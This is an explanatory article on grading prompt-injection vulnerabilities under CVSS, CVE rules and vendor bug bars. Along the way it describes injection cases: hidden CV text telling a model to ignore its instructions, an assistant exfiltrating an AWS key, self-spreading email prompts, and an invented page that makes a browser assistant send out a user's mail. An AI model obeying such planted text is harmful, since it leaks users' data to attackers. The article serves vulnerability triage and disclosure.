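# How the severity of AI prompt-injection vulnerabilities is graded

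## What is being graded when someone reports a prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM). The attacker places text where the model will read it, worded so that the model acts on it as instructions. Security researchers report flaws that allow these attacks to developers, much as they report flaws in ordinary software. Someone then grades the report, usually with a level from low to critical or a number from 0 to 10. The grade helps developers decide how soon to fix the flaw, whether to publish it and how much to pay the finder. Grading is difficult because many of these attacks work only if a person visits a page and asks an assistant for something, and the model then follows the attacker's instructions, which it may do on one attempt and not on the next.

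### How a page becomes an instruction

When an assistant summarises a web page, its software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's contents into one long text, the prompt. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and adds it to the text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing in this process separates instructions from the material to be summarised. The vulnerability arises when developers rely on the model's output as if that separation existed.

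His example is a recruiting tool that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the job requirements. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV, and the model may do so. Under *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of LLM risks, an injection can be in any content the model parses, whether or not humans can see it.

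Engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers can prevent SQL injection almost completely by using a "parameterised query", which sends the user's input separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. LLMs have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to favour its original instructions, mark the untrusted part of the prompt, or scan for suspicious phrases, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and he thinks a complete fix may never come. He prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on his behalf.

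According to David C, if an assistant can call tools, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. This matters for grading because the same planted sentence might produce a silly poem in one product and empty a mailbox in another.

In direct injection, the simpler form, the attacker types to the model himself. One example is a November 2026 record in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's incident-response centre. The record concerns OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. A logged-in user could send the assistant a crafted message and make it reveal its hidden instructions without anyone else having to do anything.

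In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the assistant reads for someone else. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a demonstration in which a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent snippets of code and an Amazon Web Services key to an outside address. The victim was the assistant's user, who had only wanted help with the documentation. Because an indirect attack runs through another person's session, its success depends partly on what that person does, and graders have to decide how much this should affect the severity grade.

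### Six links, and who controls them

In an invented example, a company sells a browser with a built-in assistant that can read the user's mail. An attacker publishes a web page containing hidden instructions. If a user opens the page and asks the assistant for a summary, the assistant follows the instructions and sends the user's mail to the attacker. The attack has six links and fails if any one of them breaks.

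| Link | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Hidden instructions on a public page | The attacker |
| Lure | Whatever brings the user to the page, such as a link | The attacker supplies it; the user decides whether to follow it |
| Trigger command | "Summarise this page" | The user |
| Compliance | The model acts on the hidden text | Nobody fully; the developer trains or filters against it, and the attacker words the text to get past |
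| Tool or channel | Access to the mailbox and a way to send data out | The developer, and the user who grants access |
| Harm | The attacker reads the user's mail | It depends on what the mailbox holds |

The attacker fully controls only the first link in the chain, but he can influence the later ones. If the product is public, he can install his own copy and try different wordings until the model complies. David C expects attackers to need this kind of trial and error, and he advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Logging helps when the trials run through the developer's own servers or a monitored deployment, but an attacker who tests on a private copy leaves much less evidence.

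Real cases differ mostly in the second and third links. In Morris II, a demonstration of a self-spreading injection that Help Net Security also describes, an AI email assistant stored a malicious email in the database it consulted when writing. It later generated new emails carrying the same malicious prompt along with sensitive information. The attack needed no separate lure because ordinary mail delivery brought the prompt to the assistant. In the case that researchers named GeminiJack, the instructions sat in Google Docs or calendar entries inside a company's data and took effect when a search retrieved them, so an employee could trigger them with a routine query. The planted text can also be short enough to fit in a file name, as in a flaw in Windsurf, a coding tool, that one of CIRCL's records describes.

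A report showing only that a model followed hidden text establishes the first and fourth links. The grader still has to find out how the text reaches a victim, what the victim must ask the assistant for, and what the assistant can access once it follows the text. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the standard catalogue entry for this kind of flaw, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual" and gives examples ranging from offensive output to an attacker executing code on the machine.

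### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it under its stated conditions. Risk also includes how likely exploitation is and how many people or systems it can reach. The two can easily differ, as they did for a flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a ticket in a project's task list). When GitLab published it in February 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attached three judgements, which the CIRCL listing reproduces: technical impact "total", exploitation "none", automatable "no". The first concerns severity. The other two concern how likely the flaw is to harm anyone, since an attack that is hard to automate is hard to run against thousands of targets at once.

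People also rank prompt injection as a category of risk, but such a ranking cannot replace a grade for an individual flaw and gives very little help to a developer assessing a specific report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of LLM risks, while acknowledging that a ranking by raw incident numbers would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP says few clean exploits reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent injection. That is plausible, but a shortage of attackers would produce the same low count, and the ranking reflects practitioners' fears as well as actual incidents.

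### A shared weakness or a flaw in one product

All current LLMs can mistake text for instructions. If this weakness alone counted as a vulnerability, every product that uses an LLM would have the same one, and no developer could fix it. Security professionals record weaknesses and vulnerabilities in separate catalogues. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists types of weakness. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly disclosed vulnerability in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability.

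The weakness class for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products whose prompts include outside data that the model fails to distinguish from the developer's directives. The class fits indirect injection less well than its title suggests. MITRE warns in its usage notes that when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, the root cause may be a different weakness. Issuers sometimes file under two classes for this reason. GCVE's database lists a vulnerability in Eclipse Theia, a programming environment in which a malicious code repository could replace the assistant's instructions, under both CWE-1427 and a class for including functionality from an untrusted source. CIRCL's page listed 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in November 2026. That count excludes any indirect injections that issuers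 filed only under another class.

The shared weakness usually becomes a reportable flaw because of something in the product around the model. According to CVE Board minutes, the programme's working group on AI found that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. In the coding-assistant demonstration, the outside address that received the key belonged to a service on Antigravity's default list of permitted destinations, which a developer can change. The CVE Program advises issuers to treat default settings that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, so a finder could argue for an identifier on that ground without blaming the model.

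An attack that only slips past a filter is harder to grade. Under rule 4.1.6, issuers should not count the bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. So a new phrasing that an injection filter misses does not, by default, qualify for an identifier. But an attacker can rephrase an injection in endless ways, as David C points out, and a finder could cite that as evidence that phrase-blocking is fundamentally ineffective and the exception applies. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, the AI working group's early answer was to judge by the result, so that a detection bypass alone generally gets no identifier but an injection that exposes personal data can get one.

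Under that approach, there is a good case for treating the browser example as a vulnerability. The person reporting it would do better to write that a web page can make this assistant send out the user's mail than that the model obeys hidden text. The first description identifies a product and a breach of confidentiality, and it gives the developer several places to intervene.

### Who gives the grade, and what follows from it

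The researcher who finds the flaw normally grades it first, in the report. That grade isn't binding, but it may well become public through the researcher's own write-up. If the developer runs a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, a triager tries to reproduce the attack, accepts or rejects the report, and assigns the severity level that payment depends on. The developer's security team grades the flaw separately, often using an internal table of severity levels, to decide what engineers should fix first and whether customers need an advisory.

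When a vulnerability is published in the CVE system, the organisation that issues its identifier writes the public record and can include its own severity score, generally under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. This organisation, called a CVE Numbering Authority, may be the developer, a research firm, a bounty provider or a national response team. Customers who never see the original report use the score to decide how urgently to update.

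In the CIRCL records, who issues the identifier and who scores the flaw vary from case to case. A researcher reported the GitLab flaw through the company's bounty programme on HackerOne, and GitLab issued the identifier and scored the flaw at 6.4, or medium. Tenable, a security company with no part in making Windsurf, issued the identifier for the file-name attack on that product and scored it at 4.6. Salesforce issued a record for an injection flaw in its Anypoint Code Builder without a score, and CISA added one of 6.5. The public description of the Salesforce flaw gives its type and the affected versions but no lure or trigger command. An outsider scoring the flaw from that description alone would have to guess at the conditions that make these attacks hard to grade.

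The CVE Program's rules give developers an advantage. The issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, should have the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, other issuers should agree, but this rule does not cover a supplier's decision that no vulnerability exists. If the supplier is unwilling to request an identifier or can't be reached, the finder can go to MITRE, the issuer of last resort, which accepts requests it judges unique and valid.

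Until recently, the US standards agency NIST also scored most CVE records itself. Its National Vulnerability Database aimed to analyse every record and add a severity score, even where the issuer had already given one. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the staff could not keep up, although they analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025. From 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) limited routine analysis to priority categories and stopped routinely adding a separate score where the issuer had given one. Anyone can still request one by email. Unless someone does, or another body such as CISA adds one, the only official score on a prompt injection may now be the one chosen by the product's developer.

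## How does CVSS turn an attack's conditions into a number?

Under CVSS, a grader describes a flaw by choosing a value for each metric on a fixed list. One metric, for example, records whether anyone besides the attacker must take part in the attack. A published method then converts the values into the score. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident-response teams, sets out the rules for the two current versions in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* and *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). The two versions use different metrics and arithmetic, and they can put the same prompt injection in different severity bands.

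In both versions, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 to 10 is critical. The score in a public record is usually the base score, which describes the flaw itself and is based on the reasonable worst case across the places where people run the product. Other metrics can adjust it for current threats or one organisation's circumstances.

### The eight base metrics in version 3.1

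Four of the eight base metrics describe how an attacker exploits the flaw, and three describe the harm. The eighth, scope, records whether the harm crosses from one "security authority" to another. A security authority is a mechanism, such as an application or an operating system, that controls who can access what. Most metric values have a fixed number, which goes into the formula.

| Metric | What the grader judges | Values and constants | Browser example |
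|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | Low or high |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 | None or required |
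| Scope | Whether the harm reaches something under another security authority | Unchanged or changed; this selects the formula | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information the attacker obtains | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | High |
| Integrity | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | None |
| Availability | How far the attacker can deny others the use of the system | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | None |

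In the browser example, the attack vector is network because the attacker publishes his page on the open web, and the privileges required are none because he needs no account on the victim's system. Confidentiality is high if the attacker obtains everything in the mailbox, or only some messages whose disclosure does direct, serious harm. Integrity and availability are none because the assistant alters nothing and keeps working. Scope is unchanged on the assumption that the browser, the assistant and the mailbox are under one authority. The example leaves attack complexity and user interaction open because graders are most likely to disagree about them.

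FIRST also says that graders should assume the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. An attack that then succeeds every time has low complexity, however much knowledge it took to devise. For example, a prompt injection whose hidden text works on every visit has low complexity even if the attacker spent a month finding the right wording.

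Under another rule, if an attack works only in a specific configuration, graders should score the product as if it were in that configuration. In the example, the user must have given the assistant access to the mailbox. Graders assume this access when they set the base score, even if only one customer in fifty has switched it on.

### Scoring the example in version 3.1

The formula calculates exploitability and impact separately and then adds them:

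- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact, if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × impact sub-score
- Impact, if scope is changed = 7.52 × (impact sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (impact sub-score − 0.02)¹⁵

With unchanged scope, the base score is impact plus exploitability. With changed scope, the grader multiplies that sum by 1.08. The score can't exceed 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. The grader rounds the score up to the next tenth, so 7.41 becomes 7.5. Changed scope also raises the constants for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.50, which doesn't affect attacks that need no privileges.

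The browser attack has the same impact however the victim triggers it. It affects only confidentiality, so the impact sub-score is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × 1 × 1, or 0.56, and the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, about 3.60. If the attack needs no interaction and has low complexity, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, about 3.89. The sum is 7.48, which rounds to a base score of 7.5.

If the attack requires someone other than the attacker to take part, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62 and exploitability falls to 2.84. If instead success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, 0.77 becomes 0.44 and exploitability falls to 2.22. If both are true, exploitability falls to 1.62.

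| Conditions | Exploitability | Impact plus exploitability | Base score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, low complexity | 3.89 | 7.48 | 7.5 | High |
| Interaction required, low complexity | 2.84 | 6.43 | 6.5 | Medium |
| No interaction, high complexity | 2.22 | 5.82 | 5.9 | Medium |
| Interaction required, high complexity | 1.62 | 5.22 | 5.3 | Medium |

Requiring the victim to take part, or rating the attack's complexity as high, is enough to move its severity from high to medium. Making both changes lowers the score further but keeps it in the medium band. If a developer and a researcher agree that the victim must take part, they will therefore both rate the attack medium, even if they disagree about complexity. If they agree that complexity is low but disagree about whether the victim must take part, one will rate the attack high and the other medium.

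The scores also depend on the assumption about scope. A grader could argue that the mailbox belongs to a separate mail service with its own access controls, and that the attack crosses from the browser into that service. The four scores then become 8.6, 7.4, 6.8 and 6.1. Required interaction alone no longer takes the attack out of the high band, since the score is 7.4, but high complexity still does, with a score of 6.8.

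The score may also depend less on the victim's part in the attack than on what the assistant can do. If the assistant could rewrite or delete any message as well as read it, the integrity impact would be high too, and the score with required interaction and unchanged scope would rise from 6.5 to 8.1. The delivery route can lower the score. FIRST classes the attack vector as local when the software isn't exposed to the network and the attacker, for example, tricks someone into opening a malicious document. If the hidden text reached the assistant this way, the score would fall from 6.5 to 5.5.

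These constants come from expert judgment, not counts of real attacks. FIRST's working group assigned metric values and severity bands to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results roughly matched. The group accepted deviations of up to half a point, so a combination it considered high could score from 6.6 to 9.3. In a draft evaluation of the equations, NIST (2022) noted that no ground truth was available and that the maintainers relied on expert opinion. The difference of about 27% between the interaction constants 0.85 and 0.62 therefore reflects how much less serious the experts considered attacks that need a victim to take part, not the share of potential victims who don't.

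### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST divided the old attack complexity metric into two. In version 3.1, high complexity could mean that an attacker had to learn details of the target's settings, defeat its exploit protections, get between the victim and a server on the network, or win a "race condition", in which an attack works only if it lands in a brief gap between two operations.

In version 4.0, attack complexity covers security measures that the attacker must evade and secrets that he must obtain separately for each target. The new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from how people deploy and run the product and are not mainly defences, such as race conditions and the need for a position on the network path. The examples for both metrics come from conventional software. An injection filter seems to fall under attack complexity, though graders dispute whether it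 should count. A model that complies only on some runs seems closer to an attack requirement.

User interaction now has three values. "None" means that only the attacker takes part. "Passive" covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as using a website that someone has altered to display malicious content. "Active" covers "specific, conscious interactions" with the vulnerable system and the attacker's material, and also cases where the user overrides a protection. FIRST's examples of active interaction include importing a file in a specific way, submitting a specific string to a web application and dismissing a security warning.

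Visiting the attacker's page resembles the passive examples. Asking for a summary is a conscious act, but also an ordinary use of the assistant, and the user doesn't know an attacker is involved. Graders can disagree about which value fits, so each value needs a score.

CVSS 4.0 drops the Scope metric. Graders instead rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent system" that the attack harms. Version 3.1 handled this awkwardly, using a single yes-or-no value to record whether harm had spread and rating only the worse-affected component. Graders still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. FIRST treats a component that exclusively serves another as part of the same system, so a database used only by one smart speaker belongs to the speaker, but a mailbox that the user also reads on a phone is harder to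 classify.

### From a formula to 270 classes

Version 4.0 bases its scores on expert comparisons instead of a single equation like the one in version 3.1. Its metrics, including the threat and environmental ones, allow about 15 million combinations of values. FIRST sorted these into 270 classes, called MacroVectors, and asked experts to compare combinations representing the classes. It used their judgements to rank the classes by severity, then gave each class a score and published the scores in a lookup file that accompanies its calculator.

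The class depends on five groupings of metrics:

| Grouping | Levels |
|---|---|
| Attack vector, privileges required and user interaction | 3 |
| Attack complexity and attack requirements | 2 |
| Harm to the vulnerable system, with the importance of that system to its owner | 5 |
| Harm to subsequent systems | 3 |
| Exploit maturity, meaning whether attacks or working exploits are known | 3 |

Multiplying the levels gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 classes. A published base score can fall into only 36 of them. Without threat or environmental information, exploit maturity stays at its most severe level, harm to the vulnerable system can take only three levels, and harm to subsequent systems can take only two.

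The lookup score applies to the most severe combinations in a class. For a milder combination, the calculator counts the single-step reductions between it and the top of its class, then subtracts a small amount based on that count and on how much lower the next classes' scores are.

Suppose the browser attack needs no interaction, faces no obstacle under either complexity or requirements, and its only effect is high harm to the vulnerable system's confidentiality. Its class has a lookup score of 8.8. The nearest top combination in that class also has low harm to integrity and high harm to availability. The browser attack has neither, so it sits three steps lower in a grouping eight steps deep. The next class down in that grouping scores 8.0, so the calculator takes three-eighths of the 0.8 difference, or 0.3. It averages this with zeros from the three other groupings that have a lower class,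 then deducts the average, 0.075, from 8.8. The result is 8.725, which rounds to 8.7.

The same method gives these scores for the other conditions, next to those from version 3.1:

| Conditions | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction, low complexity | 7.5, high | 8.7, high |
| Passive interaction, low complexity | 6.5, medium | 7.1, high |
| Active interaction, low complexity | 6.5, medium | 6.9, medium |
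| No interaction, high complexity | 5.9, medium | 8.2, high |
| Passive interaction, high complexity | 5.3, medium | 6.0, medium |
| Active interaction, high complexity | 5.3, medium | 5.9, medium |

In the version 4.0 column, attack requirements are set to none. A grader who chose low complexity with attack requirements present would get the same scores as in the high-complexity rows, because version 4.0 groups the two metrics together.

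CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 reverse the relative weight of complexity and interaction. Under 3.1, high complexity alone takes 1.6 points off the browser attack's score, and required interaction takes off 1.0. Under 4.0, high complexity alone takes off only 0.5 and leaves the attack in the high band, while passive interaction takes off 1.6. A developer who argues that the model's unreliable compliance makes this attack less severe therefore has a much stronger case under 3.1. Readers comparing two prompt injections need to know which version produced each score before they conclude that one is worse.

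The scores for passive and active interaction are only 0.2 apart, but they fall on either side of the boundary between high and medium. Both combinations are in the same class, with a lookup score of 7.2, and only the small deduction separates them. FIRST intended these deductions to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, has produced a version of the method that turns each class directly into a severity band without using numbers, so passive and active interaction get the same band here. If a developer's deadline for a fix depends on the word "high", an argument over whether "summarise this page" is active or passive could decide the deadline, although the experts' judgements hardly support a distinction that fine.

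Treating the mailbox as separate from the browser has opposite effects in the two versions of CVSS. In version 3.1, moving the mailbox outside the browser's authority raised the score from 7.5 to 8.6. In version 4.0, the score for an attack without user interaction falls from 8.7 to 7.7 if the mailbox counts as a subsequent system and nothing in the browser itself leaks.

### An attack that works one time in twenty

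Suppose the hidden text on the attacker's page makes the assistant send out the mail one out of every twenty times it summarizes the page. No base metric in either version of CVSS records this success rate.

In version 3.1, the closest metric to a success rate is attack complexity. Low complexity means that "An attacker can expect repeatable success when attacking the vulnerable component", which a success rate of 5% hardly satisfies. High complexity means that the attacker must put measurable effort into preparation or execution before expecting to succeed. FIRST adds in a footnote that the definition doesn't specify how much effort. If the attack requires user interaction, a grader who chooses high complexity gives it 5.3, whether it works half the time, 5% of the time or one time in a thousand. Choosing high instead of low complexity multiplies exploitability by 0.44/0.77, or about 0.57.

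Entering the real success rate into the formula would not make the score proportional to expected harm. If a grader multiplied the exploitability of 2.84 by 0.05, which FIRST's rules don't allow, exploitability would fall to 0.14 and the total to about 3.7, nearly all of it from impact. Expected harm is an attack's harm multiplied by its chance of success, but the formula adds impact and exploitability. Halving the chance of success would therefore halve the expected harm but reduce the score by less than half.

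Version 4.0 excludes the success rate from attack complexity. FIRST writes that this metric "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts it would take" for the attacker to succeed. The attack requirements metric accounts for the success rate better. When such requirements are present, an attack "may succeed only occasionally", and in the example of a race condition, the attacker may have to try several times against one target. The metric still has only two values, so an attack that succeeds once in twenty attempts can again receive the same grade as one that succeeds once in two.

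A grader could also mark attack requirements as present in two quite different situations. The hidden text might work every time on one installation in twenty, perhaps because of an unusual setting, or one time in twenty on every installation. In the first case, repeated attempts against a resistant installation achieve nothing. In the second, a user who often summarises pages that the attacker controls will probably lose her mail eventually. Under the configuration rule, graders also assume whatever setting the attack needs, which could leave the requirement out of the score in the first case.

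A grader also cannot make the score reflect a second obstacle. The grouping of complexity and requirements has two levels, one for attacks that face neither obstacle and one for attacks that face either or both. The calculator ignores a grouping when there is no lower level to compare with, so an attack with both obstacles gets no larger deduction than an attack with one. The browser attack with active interaction scores 5.9 whether the attacker must get past a filter, depend on an unreliable model, or do both.

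The User Interaction metric is also limited in that it records whether someone must take part, and in version 4.0 how deliberately, but not what share of users would do so. An attack triggered by a request that nearly every user makes each morning can have the same value as one that needs a request few users would ever type.

A grader can still preserve some of this information in the vector string, a line of abbreviations that lists every value behind the score. In the string for the 6.5 in version 3.1, for example, "AV:N" stands for a network attack vector and "UI:R" for required user interaction. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the string with it. Readers can then see that "UI:R" lowered the score and decide whether they agree. The string doesn't include a success rate, so the grader has to state that separately, along with the number of attempts.

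### What threat and environmental metrics add

Threat metrics, called "temporal" metrics in version 3.1, adjust the score as attackers learn more about a flaw. One of the version 3.1 metrics, exploit code maturity, is the closest CVSS comes to grading how reliably an attack works. An exploit that works in every situation can be "high", one that works in most situations is "functional", and one that works only in some and may need substantial changes by a skilled attacker is "proof of concept". The score is multiplied by 1, 0.97 or 0.94 respectively. A published injection that works one time in twenty could reasonably count as proof of concept, and the score for the browser attack with required interaction and low complexity would then fall from 6.5 to 6.2. The lowest multiplier, for an exploit that exists only in theory, is 0.91, so this metric can't lower a score by more than 9%.

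The other two temporal metrics concern whether a fix exists and how confident people are that the flaw is real. An official fix lowers the score by about 5% before rounding.

Version 4.0 keeps only exploit maturity and gives it far more weight. Its values are "attacked", for reported attacks or tools that make attacks easier; "proof of concept", for public exploit code without any known attacks; and "unreported", when none of these is known. It drops the wording about working in most or all situations. If a researcher has published the browser attack and nobody has reported its use, the score with active interaction and low complexity falls from 6.9 to 5.5. That reduction is much larger than in version 3.1, but it reflects what attackers are known to have done with the flaw. The success rate doesn't affect it, so a reliable injection and an unreliable one get the same reduction if both are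 public and neither has a reported attack.

When nobody supplies this information, the 4.0 calculator defaults to "attacked". The producer of a score usually doesn't know what threats each customer faces, and FIRST leaves the threat and environmental metrics to the organisations that use the product. Published base scores are therefore high by design, and customers are expected to lower them. Version 4.0 labels a base score alone CVSS-B and one with both threat and environmental adjustments CVSS-BTE, and FIRST recommends showing the label with the number.

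Environmental metrics let a customer adapt the score to its own setup by replacing any base value. If a company has disconnected the assistant from all mailboxes, it can set the confidentiality impact to none, and the browser attack's score for that company becomes 0. A company that has added its own outbound filter can also account for it here, because FIRST directs graders to leave defences specific to one target out of the base score. Customers can also raise values, for example if they have removed a safeguard that the product normally includes.

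The customer can also state how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm it. In version 3.1, the score for the browser attack that requires interaction and has low complexity rises from 6.5 to 8.3 for an organisation that rates confidentiality as highly important, perhaps a law firm, and falls to 4.7 for one that rates it as less important. Version 4.0 assumes high importance unless the customer chooses otherwise, so a customer that considers its mail especially sensitive can't use this setting to raise the score.

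Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, including whether attackers can automate the attack and how much they gain from each success, but these never change the score. FIRST excludes the number of affected customers from CVSS, so the browser attack's base score doesn't depend on how many people use the product.

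## How do developers' own severity tables and bounty rules treat these attacks?

Developers also grade reports under their own rules. A bug bar is a published table that assigns severity levels to types of vulnerability. Bounty programme rules state which reports qualify for payment and often how much each type can earn. In both, developers can consider factors that CVSS base scores leave out, such as how often an attack works or how important the product is. They can also decide that some attacks don't count as vulnerabilities.

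### Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems

Microsoft publishes a bug bar for AI systems, which its Security Response Center uses as a guideline when triaging reports. The severity levels, from highest to lowest, are critical, important, moderate and low. A prompt injection's level depends on what the attacker achieves and whether a user has to take part.

| What the attacker can do | User interaction | Severity |
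|---|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | None, for example "zero click" | Critical |
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Some, for example "one or more clicks" | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Not specified | No level listed |

The browser attack counts as "important" under this table because the victim must open the attacker's page and ask for a summary. If the assistant summarised incoming mail automatically, the attacker could send the hidden text as an email, and the same theft would count as "critical".

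These labels don't match the CVSS bands. The same two cases were only high and medium under CVSS 3.1, with low complexity and unchanged scope.

Microsoft's bug bar assigns the same level to all attacks that need user interaction, whether they take one click or ten, and doesn't distinguish the lure from the trigger command. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but doesn't say how much this can change the level. A triager might lower the grade of an injection that works one time in twenty or depends on an odd request, but a researcher couldn't predict this from the table.

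The prompt-injection rows also don't account for how sensitive the stolen data is, although Microsoft grades some other AI flaws that way. For "input extraction", in which an attacker makes a model reveal what another user typed, Microsoft rates the flaw important if the text was confidential and low if it was general or public. The theft of a confidential message could therefore be rated critical if an injected assistant sent it out with no click from the victim, but important if the attacker got the model to reveal it directly. Microsoft may grade the injection higher because an assistant with tools can often reach far more than one user's recent inputs, but the higher rating applies even when the attacker gets only one message.

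### Attacks that change only what the assistant writes

Hidden text on a page can also make an assistant give a false summary without stealing anything. Microsoft lists no severity level for this attack, shown in the third row of the table, but its other rules suggest that it would rarely get a high one. Microsoft defines prompt injection as causing unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". It assesses content problems separately, classing them as in or out of scope for investigation without rating their severity.

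One of the content categories is false or misleading material created to deceive the public. A planted page that made the assistant misreport an election result might therefore lead to an investigation but not a severity level. A summary that gives the user a fraudster's phone number as the bank's helpline is harder to classify, because the assistant leaks nothing and takes no action, but the user may lose money by trusting the summary.

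The original 2023 version of the bug bar was clearer about such cases. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* used the term "command injection" and explained that adding text to a prompt was not in itself a vulnerability. The text had to change the model's behaviour substantially. A manipulated response that only the attacker saw was out of scope, while one shown directly to other users, or used in decisions that affected them, received a higher severity. The false bank number would have counted under that rule because the victim reads it.

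Microsoft's current rules also exclude extraction of a model's hidden instructions, which the 2023 version listed as a type of vulnerability. The OpsTree REMS flaw, which exposed an assistant's hidden instructions, has a CVE record but would not count as a vulnerability under the current rules.

### What counted as interaction in Microsoft's older rules

Microsoft had rules on user interaction long before it graded AI systems. Its *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* is an illustrative table from the Security Development Lifecycle, the company's process for building secure software. In the table, a grader may lower an attack that compromises a server from critical to important if it needs user interaction, depending on whether that interaction is "extensive".

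Microsoft counts typing in a website's address or clicking through a yes-or-no decision as extensive user interaction, but not clicking a link in an email or previewing a message. It explains that the distinction helps customers tell fast-spreading attacks from those that slow down because each victim has to do something. Extensive interaction affects severity only for the types of flaw where the table mentions it, and it can't bring an elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains more access than intended, below a rating of important.

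The AI bug bar is more lenient than the sample on this point. Under the sample, following an emailed link to the attacker's page does not count as extensive user action, but under the AI bug bar that click is enough to lower an injection from critical to important. The sample has no example like "summarise this page". Such a request seems closer to previewing a message than to typing in an unfamiliar address, since people make it routinely and without weighing the risk.

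The sample is more lenient about the harm itself. For software on a user's own computer, it rates a flaw important if an attacker can use it to find and read personal information, with or without interaction, and critical if the attacker can run code or gain more privilege than intended. The browser attack is therefore important under both tables, but a version with no interaction becomes critical only under the AI table. A grader could still justify a critical rating under the sample by arguing that the attacker has gained the assistant's access to the mailbox, which is more privilege than intended.

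In the sample, Microsoft also rates an attack that takes over a user's computer as important instead of critical if it triggers any kind of warning prompt, regardless of how good the prompt is or how likely users are to click through it. The AI table has no matching rule. A browser that asked "Send this email?" before each message would presumably turn a zero-click injection into one that needs a click, even if most users approved such requests without reading them.

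### Google's reward programme for AI products

In October 2023, Google (2023) announced criteria for AI flaws as an extension of its bounty programme. Under the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a prompt injection qualified if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the state of the victim's account or assets. It also qualified if it entered a tool whose response directly affected decisions about users. Read literally, the condition about changed state excluded an attack that only copied someone's mail, but a general clause covered any other valid security or abuse issue.

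The 2023 programme set payments by impact and probability. An attack rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, one rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only a hall of fame credit. Impact depended partly on how many users were at risk, and probability partly on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. The panel could pay less if an attack required unusual user interaction.

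In October 2025 Google replaced these criteria with a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a single set of rules for both abuse and security in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. The new categories are based on an attack's effect on its victim or on Google, regardless of the technique used. The amounts below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

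| Category | What the attack does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Modifies a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Places lasting HTML code where other users see it on a Google-branded site, without a warning that a user supplied it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
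| Context manipulation | Makes lasting changes to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
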